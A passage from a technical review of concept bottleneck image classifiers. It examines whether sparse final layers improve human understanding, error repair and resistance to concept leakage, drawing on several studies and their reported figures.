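Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help. They suggest that a dense and a sparse model often have similar top-five concepts, and that the raters could not see how much those five contributed to the decision. They estimate that the top five contribute a few percent in the dense model and often 60–70% in the sparse one.

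The design of the study supports the second part of this explanation. To keep the task simple, the team removed the size of each contribution and the bar that combines all the other concepts, so raters could not see how much of the prediction the listed concepts explained. The first part is less certain. Raters should find a list less reasonable if it has entries like "a marshmallow", which appeared in the dense model's toy-poodle chart. But the interface showed only concepts with a positive score and a positive weight, which may have removed some of the odder entries from the dense lists.

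A follow-up could test the team's explanation by showing raters the same lists with the share of the decision that each list covers. If it is right, raters should then prefer the sparse model. That wouldn't show that they understood the model better, since they might just choose the larger percentage.

The reasons raters gave support the same conclusion. They chose "more relevant to the image" about 80% of the time, "more relevant to prediction" about 60%, and "more informative" only about 30%. A person can judge whether a concept is relevant to an image without knowing anything about the model, so a list of plainly visible things will do well whether or not the model relied on them.

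This null result is compatible with the large effect that Wong and colleagues found, because the two studies chose their five items differently. Wong and colleagues drew them at random from the features with substantial weights for a class, while the study with the null result took the five largest contributions to a single decision. Sparsity may leave the top of the list much the same and mainly remove items further down. It would then help readers because a short list is nearly complete, not because the top concepts make more sense. Raters who see only the top five cannot notice that benefit.

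Srivastava and colleagues used the same format to compare VLG-CBM with two earlier models, Label-free CBM and LM4CV. For each comparison, three workers rated the top-five lists for each of 200 photographs. A score of 5 meant VLG-CBM's explanation was strongly more reasonable, 1 meant the other model's was, and 3 meant a tie. VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV.

With 600 ratings in each comparison, these averages are probably too far from 3 to be due to chance, but the advantage is small. The standard deviation was 1.54 in both comparisons, slightly more than the 1.41 expected if raters chose among the five answers at random, so many raters must have had strong opinions, some in each direction.

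The result does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the models also differ in their concept layers and vocabularies. VLG-CBM's explanations seldom refer to missing properties. On CUB, such "NOT" concepts make up 0.56% of its top-five entries, compared with 23.10% for Label-free CBM. This difference alone could have swayed the raters, unless the interface hid the "NOT" concepts, as the earlier study's did. The description of the study does not give the NEC for any model.

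If raters had seen the baselines at an NEC of 5, the comparison would have been closer to one of concept quality alone. Srivastava and colleagues produced such explanations for their three bird photographs, but inspected them themselves and did not show them to raters. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they would have needed to compare several versions of VLG-CBM with the same concept layer and different final layers. They left LaBo out of the study because its top five concepts account for so little of a prediction. That is a sensible reason not to trust a list of those five concepts, but leaving LaBo out meant that raters never judged the model in which this problem is most severe.

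### Looking for faults

Two further experiments by Wong and colleagues come closer to an auditor's task, which is to find out what is wrong with a model. In the first, they looked for cases where a model relies on the background of a photograph. They used a standard ImageNet network with either its dense head or a sparse one, and for each head chose 1,000 pairs of classes for which the same feature had substantial weight. Workers saw the names of the two classes and the three photographs from each that most activated the feature. They said whether the six photographs had a pattern in common and, if so, described it and judged whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings.

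Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse head than for the dense one. The patterns they identified included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel", both of which they classed as part of the surroundings. So people can recognise a questionable dependence once someone shows them the right feature and photographs, and the features a sparse head selects seem easier to recognise.

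Workers assigned a smaller share of the sparse head's patterns to the surroundings. The sparse head may rely less on backgrounds, or its background features may be harder to spot. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew beforehand which features responded to the background.

For the second experiment, Wong and colleagues collected 5,673 photographs that a sparse model misclassified but got right when they set a single feature to zero, and used 1,330 of them. Workers saw each photograph with pictures of two features, without any class names. One was the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other was either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, a random one.

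Workers said that the responsible feature matched the photograph in 70.70% of cases, compared with 16.63% for the random feature. In 60.12% of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature for the correct class. So most of these errors had a cause that a person could see in the photograph. But the team had already found the error and the responsible feature, and the workers didn't know that the model had made a mistake. The experiment also had no dense head for comparison, so it doesn't show whether sparsity made the errors easier to understand.

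The other studies could not measure error detection. Oikarinen and colleagues used only photographs that all four models had classified correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs on which the explanation agreed with the model, so a worker who marked every concept correctly was certain to see the right class get the highest score. Both choices are reasonable for comparing how people read explanations, but they exclude the cases in which an auditor would most need an explanation.

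Together, these experiments are good evidence that people learn more about a model from a few items of a sparse head than from a few items of a dense one, at least when the features are unnamed. They provide no evidence that people predict a CBM better when its head has 5 concepts per class rather than 30. Participants never had to work through a complete row and list what a class depends on, or predict the effect of changing a weight.

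An experiment on auditing could keep one concept layer fixed and fit heads with 5 concepts per class, 30 concepts per class, and all of them. The researchers would add a fault to some classes, such as making "lemon" depend on "supermarket label", by training on images in which the two usually occur together. Participants would then search the rows for faulty classes within a time limit, using the same search tools for every head. False alarms would matter as much as the faults they found, because the penalty may keep an odd-sounding concept instead of a sensible near-duplicate, which can make a short row look suspicious even if the class has no fault. The researchers would also have to check that each head had learned the fault, since a strong penalty might remove "supermarket label" from the row while the same information reached the class through another concept.

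## Does a sparse final layer make errors easier to find and fix?

Someone who finds a wrong prediction has to work out which part of the model caused it, because each cause needs a different repair. Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the mistakes of their ImageNet model, Label-free CBM, into four types.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous label | a reasonable answer that doesn't match the label | none needed in the model |
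| Missing concept | a barn spider classified as a European garden spider | add concepts and retrain the concept layer and head |
| Wrong concept score | a strainer with a high score for "a hat", classified as a poke bonnet | correct the score on that image |
| Wrong head weight | a hamper classified as a shopping basket | change the weights |

Editing the final layer fixes only the last type of error. Oikarinen and colleagues don't report how common each type is, so we don't know how many of the model's roughly 14,000 errors on the 50,000 validation images come from bad weights.

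They attribute an error to the weights if the label is right and the concepts with the highest scores fit the image. This check is incomplete, because a wrong score further down the list can also change the prediction. Sparsity helps because a person comparing two classes has to check at most about 70 scores to rule out a wrong one, instead of all 4,505 with a dense head.

### Editing two weights

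To repair a weight error, Oikarinen and colleagues look for a concept that scores high on the image, matters for the true class but not the predicted one, and should have little effect on other images. In one case, the model classified a hamper as a shopping basket. The image's five highest-scoring concepts included "a fishing net", "a laundry basket" and "made of rope or string". They looked up how the two classes differ, found that hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, and chose "made of rope or string".

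They then raise the concept's weight for the true class by $\Delta w$ and lower its weight for the predicted class by the same amount:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2s}$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the predicted class's lead over the true class, $s$ is the concept's score on the image, and $b$ is the lead the true class should have after the edit, usually between 0.2 and 2. The formula has a factor of 2 because both class scores change, each by $\Delta w \times s$.

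Suppose a final layer gives a photograph of a lemon 3.6 points for "orange" and 3.0 for "lemon", and the concept "pointed end" has a score of 1.5. To put "lemon" ahead by 0.3, an edit must raise the concept's weight for "lemon" and lower its weight for "orange" by (0.6 + 0.3) / (2 × 1.5) = 0.3 each. This adds 0.45 to the lemon score and subtracts 0.45 from the orange score, which brings them to 3.45 and 3.15.

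The same edit affects every other image. An orange with a "pointed end" score of 1.0 loses 0.6 points of its lead over "lemon", and the model will misclassify it if the lead was smaller than that. A lime with a score of 2.0 gains 0.6 points for "lemon", although the edit had nothing to do with limes. The side effects are worse if the chosen concept has a low score on the original image. If "pointed end" had scored only 0.1, the weights would have had to change by 4.5, several times the size of the largest weights in the ImageNet model.

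Oikarinen and colleagues report five beneficial edits, which changed ten weights. On the validation images, the edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They note that the ten affected classes have 500 validation images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions is 4.2 percentage points on those images. This calculation assumes that all the changes fell within those classes, but an edit can also change predictions for other classes, as the lime example shows.

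A more serious problem is that they seem to have chosen and scored the edits on the same images. They judged whether an edit was beneficial by its effect on the validation set, and they describe no separate test set. They also don't say how many edits they tried and rejected.

Selection alone could produce much of the gain. Suppose each edit changes 11 predictions, correcting the image that prompted it and being equally likely to fix or break each of the other ten. If a researcher keeps only edits that fix more than they break, five such edits will show an average net gain of about 15 without improving accuracy on new images. The reported gain of 21 is not far above that. The experiment shows that a person can correct a chosen mistake without much damage elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that hand edits improve accuracy in general. A fairer test would choose the edits on half of the validation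 images and score them on the other half.

Retraining the head also erases edits to its weights. With the same data and penalty, the solver returns to the old weights, and someone has to make the edits again.

Sparsity makes a weight error easier to recognise, but the repair doesn't require a sparse head, and the correction is no easier to calculate with one. The concept layer produces the same concept scores whichever head follows it, and the formula uses only two class scores and one concept score.

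### Correcting one score on one image

If the concept score is wrong, a user can overwrite it. For the strainer, Oikarinen and colleagues changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which changed the prediction from "poke bonnet", a type of hat, to "strainer". Since the scores are standardised, 0 means an average amount of "hat", so a user who is confident that the image shows no hat might need to enter a negative score.

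De Santis and colleagues corrected a skin-lesion error in the same way. Zeroing the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" removed a false diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma. Their model had an NCC of 5, and four or five concepts explained most of the decision, so a reader had few candidates to check. Both corrections are single examples, and neither paper measures how often zeroing one concept is enough to fix an error.

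Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the ImageNet errors made by their model, which had a sparse head on unnamed features. But they knew the right answers and could tell when a change had worked. A user who doesn't know the true class has to judge from the image which feature's score is wrong. Wong and colleagues give no matching rate for a dense head in their main results. That rate might well be lower, since each feature usually contributes less, but a small change can still reverse a close decision.

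Such corrections also leave the model unchanged, so the same fault can affect the next image.

### Deleting a concept from a class

A more lasting repair is to stop a class from using a concept at all. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on models with known faults. They built ten scenarios from MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. In each scenario, one of five classes always appeared with the same other thing during training. For example, every training photograph of a table in one scenario also contained a dog, while the test photographs showed tables with cats.

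The simplest edit sets the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero. A second version also scales up the remaining positive weights for "table" so that the positive weights have the same sum as before. The table gives average accuracies in percent, which appear to cover only the affected class. The hybrid model has an extra linear layer directly from the backbone features to the classes.

| Model | Unedited | Concept deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Retrained on images like the test images |
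|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid model | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Deletion alone helped the post-hoc CBM in five of the ten scenarios and hurt it in three. It probably hurt because "dog" had supplied some of the points that "table" needed to beat the other classes. Rescaling makes up for the lost points, and the rescaled model did better than the unedited one in eight scenarios and no worse in the other two. However, larger weights may also make the model predict "table" more often in general, which would look like an improvement if accuracy were measured only on tables.

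The hybrid model gained less from both edits. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that its extra layer still holds information about dogs, which editing the concept weights cannot remove.

In these scenarios the researchers already knew which concept was at fault. In a second experiment, they asked 30 volunteers, mostly machine-learning practitioners and researchers, to find the unwanted concepts in nine scenarios. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They didn't know what the companion was, and saw no accuracy figures until they had finished every scenario.

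| Edit to the post-hoc CBM | Accuracy on the affected class (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0 |
| Random deletion of as many concepts | 60.4 |
| Deletion by participants | 71.9 |
| Deletion by a search that used test images | 74.0 |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4 |

Participants deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average, in about 34 seconds. All 30 improved the model's average accuracy, and 8 improved it in every scenario. In the scenario where keyboards had always appeared with cats, deletions in the hybrid model raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8%, and accuracy over all five classes from 76.4% to 81.1%. The keyboard gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by 5.4 points, and the actual rise was 4.7, so the other classes lost little accuracy.

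This is good evidence that people can use concept weights to repair a shortcut, meaning a cue that works in the training images but not elsewhere. The task was easier than a real audit, though, because participants had been told which class was affected and to remove concepts that might stop the model from generalising. They didn't have to find the faulty class or recognise when a class needed no repair. The study also provides little evidence about sparsity, because a list of the ten largest weights is just as long for a dense head.

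### Why deletion can fail

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) give two reasons why deleting a concept may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it performs badly without it.

The experiments used datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset of water birds and land birds in which 95% of the water birds in the training images appear against water. In the version of MetaShift used, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Performance was measured by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land.

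Six computer science graduate students marked unwanted concepts in a post-hoc CBM and in PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical image patches instead of phrases. The table gives average worst-group accuracies in percent. CBDebug is the retraining method Enouen and Galhotra propose.

| Model and dataset | Original | Deleted | Deleted, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
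| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Deleting unwanted concepts made the post-hoc CBM much worse on both datasets, especially CelebA. In this set of face photographs, the model had to tell blonde from dark hair, and gender was the shortcut. A language model, GPT-3.5, marked the unwanted concepts. Deleting them reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

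Ordinary retraining repairs much of this damage but can bring the shortcut back, because the shortcut still helps predict the labels of the training images. On Waterbirds, the original model's main concepts for land birds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and retraining, the top five concepts included "bamboo" for land birds and "water" for water birds. On MetaShift, the original list for cats included "bookcase", and the retrained list included "bedroom".

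Sparsity may have contributed to this problem. The students saw only the concepts that the head was using, roughly 10 to 30 out of a few hundred. If a concept such as "bamboo" had a weight of zero, it would not be on that list, and nobody could mark it as unwanted. It would still be in the vocabulary, though, and could replace "forest" when the head was refitted. A safer procedure would search the whole vocabulary for concepts whose scores rise and fall with those of the deleted ones, and delete these too before retraining.

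CBDebug changes the training data instead. It scores every training image on the deleted concepts and pairs these scores with the image's class label. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish these real pairs from pairs with shuffled labels. Each image gets the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the estimated probability that its pair is shuffled. Water birds on land don't fit the usual pattern, so their pairs look shuffled and their weights are high. In one run, their average weight was 7.1, compared with 0.6 for water birds on water. The method also blends pictures of deleted concepts into images with low weights, keeps those images' class labels, and retrains the model on the resulting data.

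This gave the best worst-group accuracy among the methods in the table, but results varied widely. For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 16 points, and reweighting without blending did slightly better, at 55.6%. Higher accuracy also didn't guarantee sensible concepts. On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but the top five concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

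The students also disagreed about which text concepts to delete from the post-hoc CBM. Their average agreement was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net's image patches. A short list of phrases therefore doesn't ensure that two auditors will make the same repair.

### What sparsity adds

None of these studies makes the same edits to a sparse head and a dense head on the same concept layer, so the case for sparsity rests on arithmetic and indirect evidence.

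Sparse heads make it easier to remove a concept's effect by deleting it without retraining. Suppose "dog", "puppy" and "pet" have identical scores on every image, and the class "table" gives them a total weight of 0.6. A sparse head may put all 0.6 on "dog", so deleting that concept removes the whole effect. A dense head trained with a penalty on squared weights gives each concept 0.2, so deleting "dog" leaves 0.4. An auditor could delete all three, but would have to find them among thousands of nonzero weights, and synonyms don't always have similar names.

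Retraining removes most of this advantage, because the sparse head can move the full 0.6 to "puppy". A dense head can restore the shortcut even more fully. The ImageNet model has 2,457 more concepts than backbone features, so a developer could delete 2,457 concepts and a refitted dense head could still reproduce the old class scores exactly, provided the remaining concepts aren't redundant. A sparse head usually can't, but as "bamboo" shows, an approximate substitute may be enough to keep the shortcut.

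Short lists may also make deletion more harmful. PIP-Net used around 100 to 200 concepts and improved slightly after deletion, while the post-hoc CBM used 10 to 30 and became much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the smaller set had left out useful concepts in favour of the dominant shortcut, so little remained once the shortcut was deleted. The two models also differ in many other ways, including their backbones and the kind of concepts they use, so the comparison can't show whether the number of concepts caused the difference.

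The best evidence for sparsity is about finding errors, and it comes from models with unnamed features. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that classifies comments as toxic or harmless. Its developers had already retrained it to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. With a sparse head, Wong and colleagues found that the features that counted against toxicity responded strongly to such words. They added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly, and the model then classified 74.4% of them as harmless. The original model, with its dense head, classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as harmless, but the problem had not been easy to see from its weights.

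Wong and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in images, though they show only examples. Workers had identified cues such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the team edited these two cues into photographs of other things, the sparse model changed its prediction to the matching class, and in some cases the dense model did too. A developer can therefore fit a sparse head to look for shortcuts even if the deployed model keeps its dense head, as long as they test each suspected shortcut on the deployed model.

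## Does limiting the number of concepts stop the model from using hidden information?

A sparse head limited to five concepts for "lemon" cannot use any other concept score for that class, but the limit does not restrict what information those five scores contain. A score can contain information about the class that its name does not mention, which is called leakage. For example, the "yellow colour" score might be slightly higher for lemons than for equally yellow bananas. The head can use that difference to recognise lemons, and the explanation will still list the concept as "yellow colour".

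*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) correlates with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), but doctors define and assess the two separately. If a learned "grade" score also contains information about stage, a doctor who reads it as grade alone will misunderstand the model's reasoning.

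Measuring leakage directly requires the true value of each concept for each image, which most large image collections lack. Researchers therefore often replace the concepts with meaningless ones as a control and check how much accuracy remains. The remaining accuracy cannot come from the meaning of the concepts' names.

### Random words as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this control on CUB in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, the paper that introduced LM4CV. They made each concept from one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary, scored every image by how well it matched each phrase in CLIP, and put a dense linear head on the scores. With 512 random phrases, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 phrases from GPT-3. With 256 random phrases, accuracy was only slightly lower, but with 64 it dropped sharply.

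Their explanation is that random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions in CLIP's vector space. Measuring an image along as many of these directions as its feature vector has dimensions captures the whole vector. The head can then use all the information in the backbone's features, regardless of what the phrases mean.

A second control supports this. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so a large set of them preserves less information than a large set of random words. With short lists, however, the wing phrases did better than the random words, so the concepts' meaning mattered only when there were few of them.

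### Why a random concept layer can be enough

Srivastava and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They consider a random concept layer, whose weights $W_c$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and never undergo training. Take any linear classifier on the backbone's $d$ features, with score $f(z) = w^\top z + b$. The best linear head on $k$ random concept scores approximates it with an expected squared error of

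$$E(k)\;\le\;\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance that the features have in any direction, and the expectation covers both the images and the random draws of the layer. The proof has three steps:

1. A head with weights $\tilde w$ on the concept scores gives the features the weights $W_c^\top \tilde w$. It can therefore produce any combination of the $k$ rows of $W_c$, and nothing else. The bias corrects any difference in averages.
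2. The $k$ rows span a subspace with a uniformly random orientation. By symmetry, this subspace contains on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the head can reproduce that part. The share $1-k/d$ is left over.
3. The features vary by at most $\lambda_{\max}$ in the leftover directions, which gives the bound. If $k \ge d$, the rows span the whole feature space and nothing is left over.

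With 2,048 features, 1,024 random concepts miss half of the squared length of $w$, and 2,048 miss none of it. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so a layer of random numbers of the same size, with a dense head, could match any linear classifier on the same backbone.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that the features vary most in the directions the head cannot reach. This may be why Yan and colleagues lost so little accuracy with 256 random phrases. The bound also applies only to dense heads, since reproducing $w$ normally takes a nonzero weight on every score. Experiments are needed to determine how much a head with five weights per class can extract from meaningless scores.

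### Random layers with five weights per class

Srivastava and colleagues fitted sparse heads to random concept layers and compared the results with those from trained concept layers. Accuracies below are in percent. The first three columns of figures are for an NEC of 5, and the last is the random layer's accuracy averaged over NECs from 5 to 30.

| Test set and backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Random layer, average |
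|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 | 77.45 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 | 47.21 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 | 39.63 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 | 40.13 |
| ImageNet, trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 | 61.97 |
| CUB, trained on CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 | 73.44 |

The CLIP rows support sparsity. At five weights per class, the random layer reaches 18.04% accuracy on ImageNet and 25.37% on CUB, far below VLG-CBM. It gains 15 to 22 points when the limit is relaxed to the average level. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage, so that accuracy under this limit reflects the meaning of the concepts. However, the random layer's 18.04% on ImageNet is still about 180 times the accuracy of guessing among a thousand classes.

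The last row is much harder to reconcile with that conclusion. When the backbone has already learned to recognise these 200 bird species, a random layer still reaches 68.91% with five weights per class, 15 points more than Label-free CBM with its named concepts. VLG-CBM scores only 7 points higher than the random layer. On this backbone, high accuracy at NEC 5 therefore cannot show that a model relies on what its concepts mean.

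A rough calculation suggests why the backbone matters so much. If there are 512 random concepts with standardised scores, and nearly all the variation in each score is between species, then each species has its own fixed pattern of 512 scores. A species' five most extreme scores are on average about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, so a head that adds these five up with the right signs gives the correct species about 14 points. For the same image, the five concepts picked for a wrong species add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the highest total among the 199 wrong species is about 6. The head can therefore easily identify the correct species from scores that have no meaning.

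If only a tenth of the variation were between species, the correct species would average about 4.5 points and would often not have the highest score. CLIP was not trained specifically on these species, so it is presumably closer to this second case. The Places365 result is also consistent with this, since the backbone there had learned objects instead of scenes and the random layer reached only 17.57%.

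A limit on the number of concepts per class also allows the head as a whole to use all 512 random scores. Similarly, the trained models that Schrodi and colleagues examined still used most of their concepts.

Concepts that measure only what their names describe may even be at a disadvantage under a tight limit. "Black wings" should have a similar score for every black-winged species, so it rules out many candidates but cannot identify a single species. A random score can differ among black-winged species, which can help the model tell them apart. This may partly explain why Label-free CBM falls below the random layer on CUB, although its smaller vocabulary (about 210 concepts against 512) may also have contributed.

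### Concept labels that give away the class

VLG-CBM outperforms the random layer in every row, so its concept layer has learned something useful. Whether it has learned the concepts depends on how Srivastava and colleagues made their training labels.

A language model first proposes concepts for each class. For each training image, the object detector Grounding DINO then searches only for the concepts proposed for that image's class. A concept gets label 1 if the detector finds it with confidence above 0.15. Every other concept in the vocabulary gets label 0, including those the detector never searched for.

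Suppose the language model proposed "yellow skin" for lemons but not for bananas. Photographs of lemons then get the label 1 whenever the detector finds yellow skin, while photographs of bananas always get 0. To predict these labels well, the concept layer has to give lemons a high "yellow skin" score and bananas a low one, which makes the score a lemon detector.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against human labels on CUB. At the 0.15 threshold, it found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct, averaged over concepts. But even a perfect detector would produce the wrong label for the banana, because bananas weren't among the concepts it was set to detect.

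Koh and colleagues had already used class-based labels, set by majority vote for each species, but their labels marked "black wings" as positive for every species with black wings. VLG-CBM treats a concept as absent from a class whenever the language model did not propose it for that class.

De Santis and colleagues tested the consequences on CUB by replacing every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza". They included "bird" so that the detector would still find some matches. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species the same and ran the official VLG-CBM code unchanged.

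With these names, VLG-CBM matched the black box's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, as it did with the real names. One or two meaningless concepts were enough for a typical decision. Neither the names nor the length of the list affected accuracy much.

They then removed the link to the classes by having the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names and, as before, rose when more concepts were allowed. With a short list of concepts, real names gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones. Both versions used the same backbone, so the difference in accuracy between them must come from the labelling.

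The test covers one dataset and comes from a paper promoting a competing model, so it would be worth replicating. But the mechanism follows directly from the labelling rule, and there was already a hint of it in VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB, which barely changes with the length of the concept list. Srivastava and colleagues show that the highest-scoring images for sample concepts match the concepts' names. However, a detector for a blue-headed species would also pass this check for the concept "blue head", because its top images would all show blue heads.

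A sparsity penalty favours such concepts. At the start of the regularisation path, concepts enter a class's row in order of their average standardised score on that class's images. With 200 equally common species and perfect yes-or-no concept scores, a concept present in a quarter of all images, including every image of a given species, has a standardised score of 1.7 on that species's images. A concept present only in that species's images has a score of 14.1, so it enters at a penalty eight times as strong.

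De Santis and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their model, M-CBM, by spreading the images labelled for each concept across classes. They concede that it still leaks. With random names, M-CBM and the corrected VLG-CBM were about equally accurate. Real names gave M-CBM a clear advantage over random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but no advantage from about 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues write that controlling NCC is not enough to eliminate leakage, and suggest that additional bottleneck layers might help.

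Their experiment with a weaker labelling model also suggests that limiting the number of concepts does not stop leakage. When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 on CUB, the agreement between concept scores and labels fell from 90.04% to 74.49% (guessing gives 50%), but classification accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only from 73.70% to 71.40%. They suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage than ImageNet because its classes take less information to separate.

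### Can a restrictive head make leakage worse?

Parisini and colleagues study leakage where the true concept values are known. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the learned score $\hat c_i$ and the true value $c_i$ reveal about the class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anything else is known. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts.

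With these scores, they identify four main causes of leakage: training that puts too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, concept scores that can carry more information than the labels (such as a continuous score for a yes-or-no property), a set of concepts too small for the task, and a head too simple for the true relation between concepts and classes, which they call a misspecified head.

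A hypothetical example shows how a head can cause leakage. Suppose an object belongs to a class if it is yellow or round, but not both. No linear head can classify all four combinations correctly from the true concept values, which are 0 or 1. But if the concept layer and the head train together, the concept layer can learn scores that differ from the true values in ways that make the head more accurate.

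| Object | True values (yellow, round) | Learned scores | Sum of scores | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| only yellow | 1, 0 | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| only round | 0, 1 | 0.4, 1.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| both | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

A head that adds the two scores and compares the sum with 1.3 now classifies every case correctly. Each concept is also correct at a threshold of 0.5, so measuring concept accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. Yet the yellow score now depends on whether the object is round. If a user replaces the yellow object's scores with the true values, 1 and 0, the sum drops to 1 and the correct prediction becomes wrong.

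Parisini and colleagues ran such an experiment on three synthetic datasets, training the concept layer and a linear head jointly. When they changed the tasks so that the classes depended non-linearly on the concepts, the accuracy of a linear head on the true concepts fell from 100% to between 69% and 86%. Leakage rose in seven of nine combinations of dataset and weight on concept accuracy, and a high weight was generally not enough to prevent it. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine combinations.

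They did not test sparse heads, but the argument seems to apply there too. If a class depends on eight concepts and the head can use only five, joint training pushes the concept layer to encode information about the other three in those five. A limit meant to reduce leakage could then increase it. An experiment that varied only the sparsity of a jointly trained head would show whether it does.

In Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM, the penalty on the head cannot change any concept score, because the developers train and freeze the concept layer before fitting the head. The head can only use leakage already present in the concept scores.

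Developers can still select for leakage without intending to. If they compare concept layers by accuracy at five concepts per class, any layer that puts class information into a few scores has an advantage, whether or not the concept names fit. VLG-CBM's labelling rule was designed to make annotation cheap and grounded in the image, not to leak class information, but the model did very well on this measure.

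Leakage scores cannot simply replace accuracy, because they require true concept values and can miss cases where a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero for ECBM, the lowest of four designs, because ECBM predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. The scores can also mislead if the concept labels are wrong. If an auditor used VLG-CBM's own training labels as the true values, a "yellow skin" detector that fires only for lemons would match them, and its CTL would be close to zero.

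### Limiting what each score carries

Since a short list of concepts does not stop leakage, some researchers restrict the scores themselves. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concept bottleneck models, which round every concept score to present or absent before the head uses it. Rounding would remove the extra information in the yellow-and-round example, where all of it lay in differences between 0.4 and 0, or between 0.6 and 1. It would not help with the lemon detector, which reveals the class even when its score is rounded.

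*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a softer limit that penalizes the total information the concepts carry about the image while keeping what is useful for predicting the class. Across six kinds of CBM and three datasets, the paper reports less leakage and higher accuracy. The penalty alone would not rule out a class detector either, because such a detector carries little information about the image beyond the class.

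In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) keep the scores but split the decision across a tree. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so a prediction relies mainly on the concepts along one path. They note that harder tasks need more concepts, which raises the risk of leakage again, and give the example of a model that classifies cats using "body paint" and "doors". They report that their model is as accurate as ordinary CBMs with the same number of concepts, and that it benefits less than they do from random concepts.

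### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage therefore cannot be accurate. For example, reptiles are hard to recognise if the concept set lacks "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the class information that the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of each score that a user changes in an intervention.

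To encourage this, he added a term to the training objective that measures classification error when all concepts are set to their true values. He tested it on CUB using a hybrid model with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units.

| | Model with little leakage | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 47.61 | 73.31 |
| Quality of concept scores (%) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

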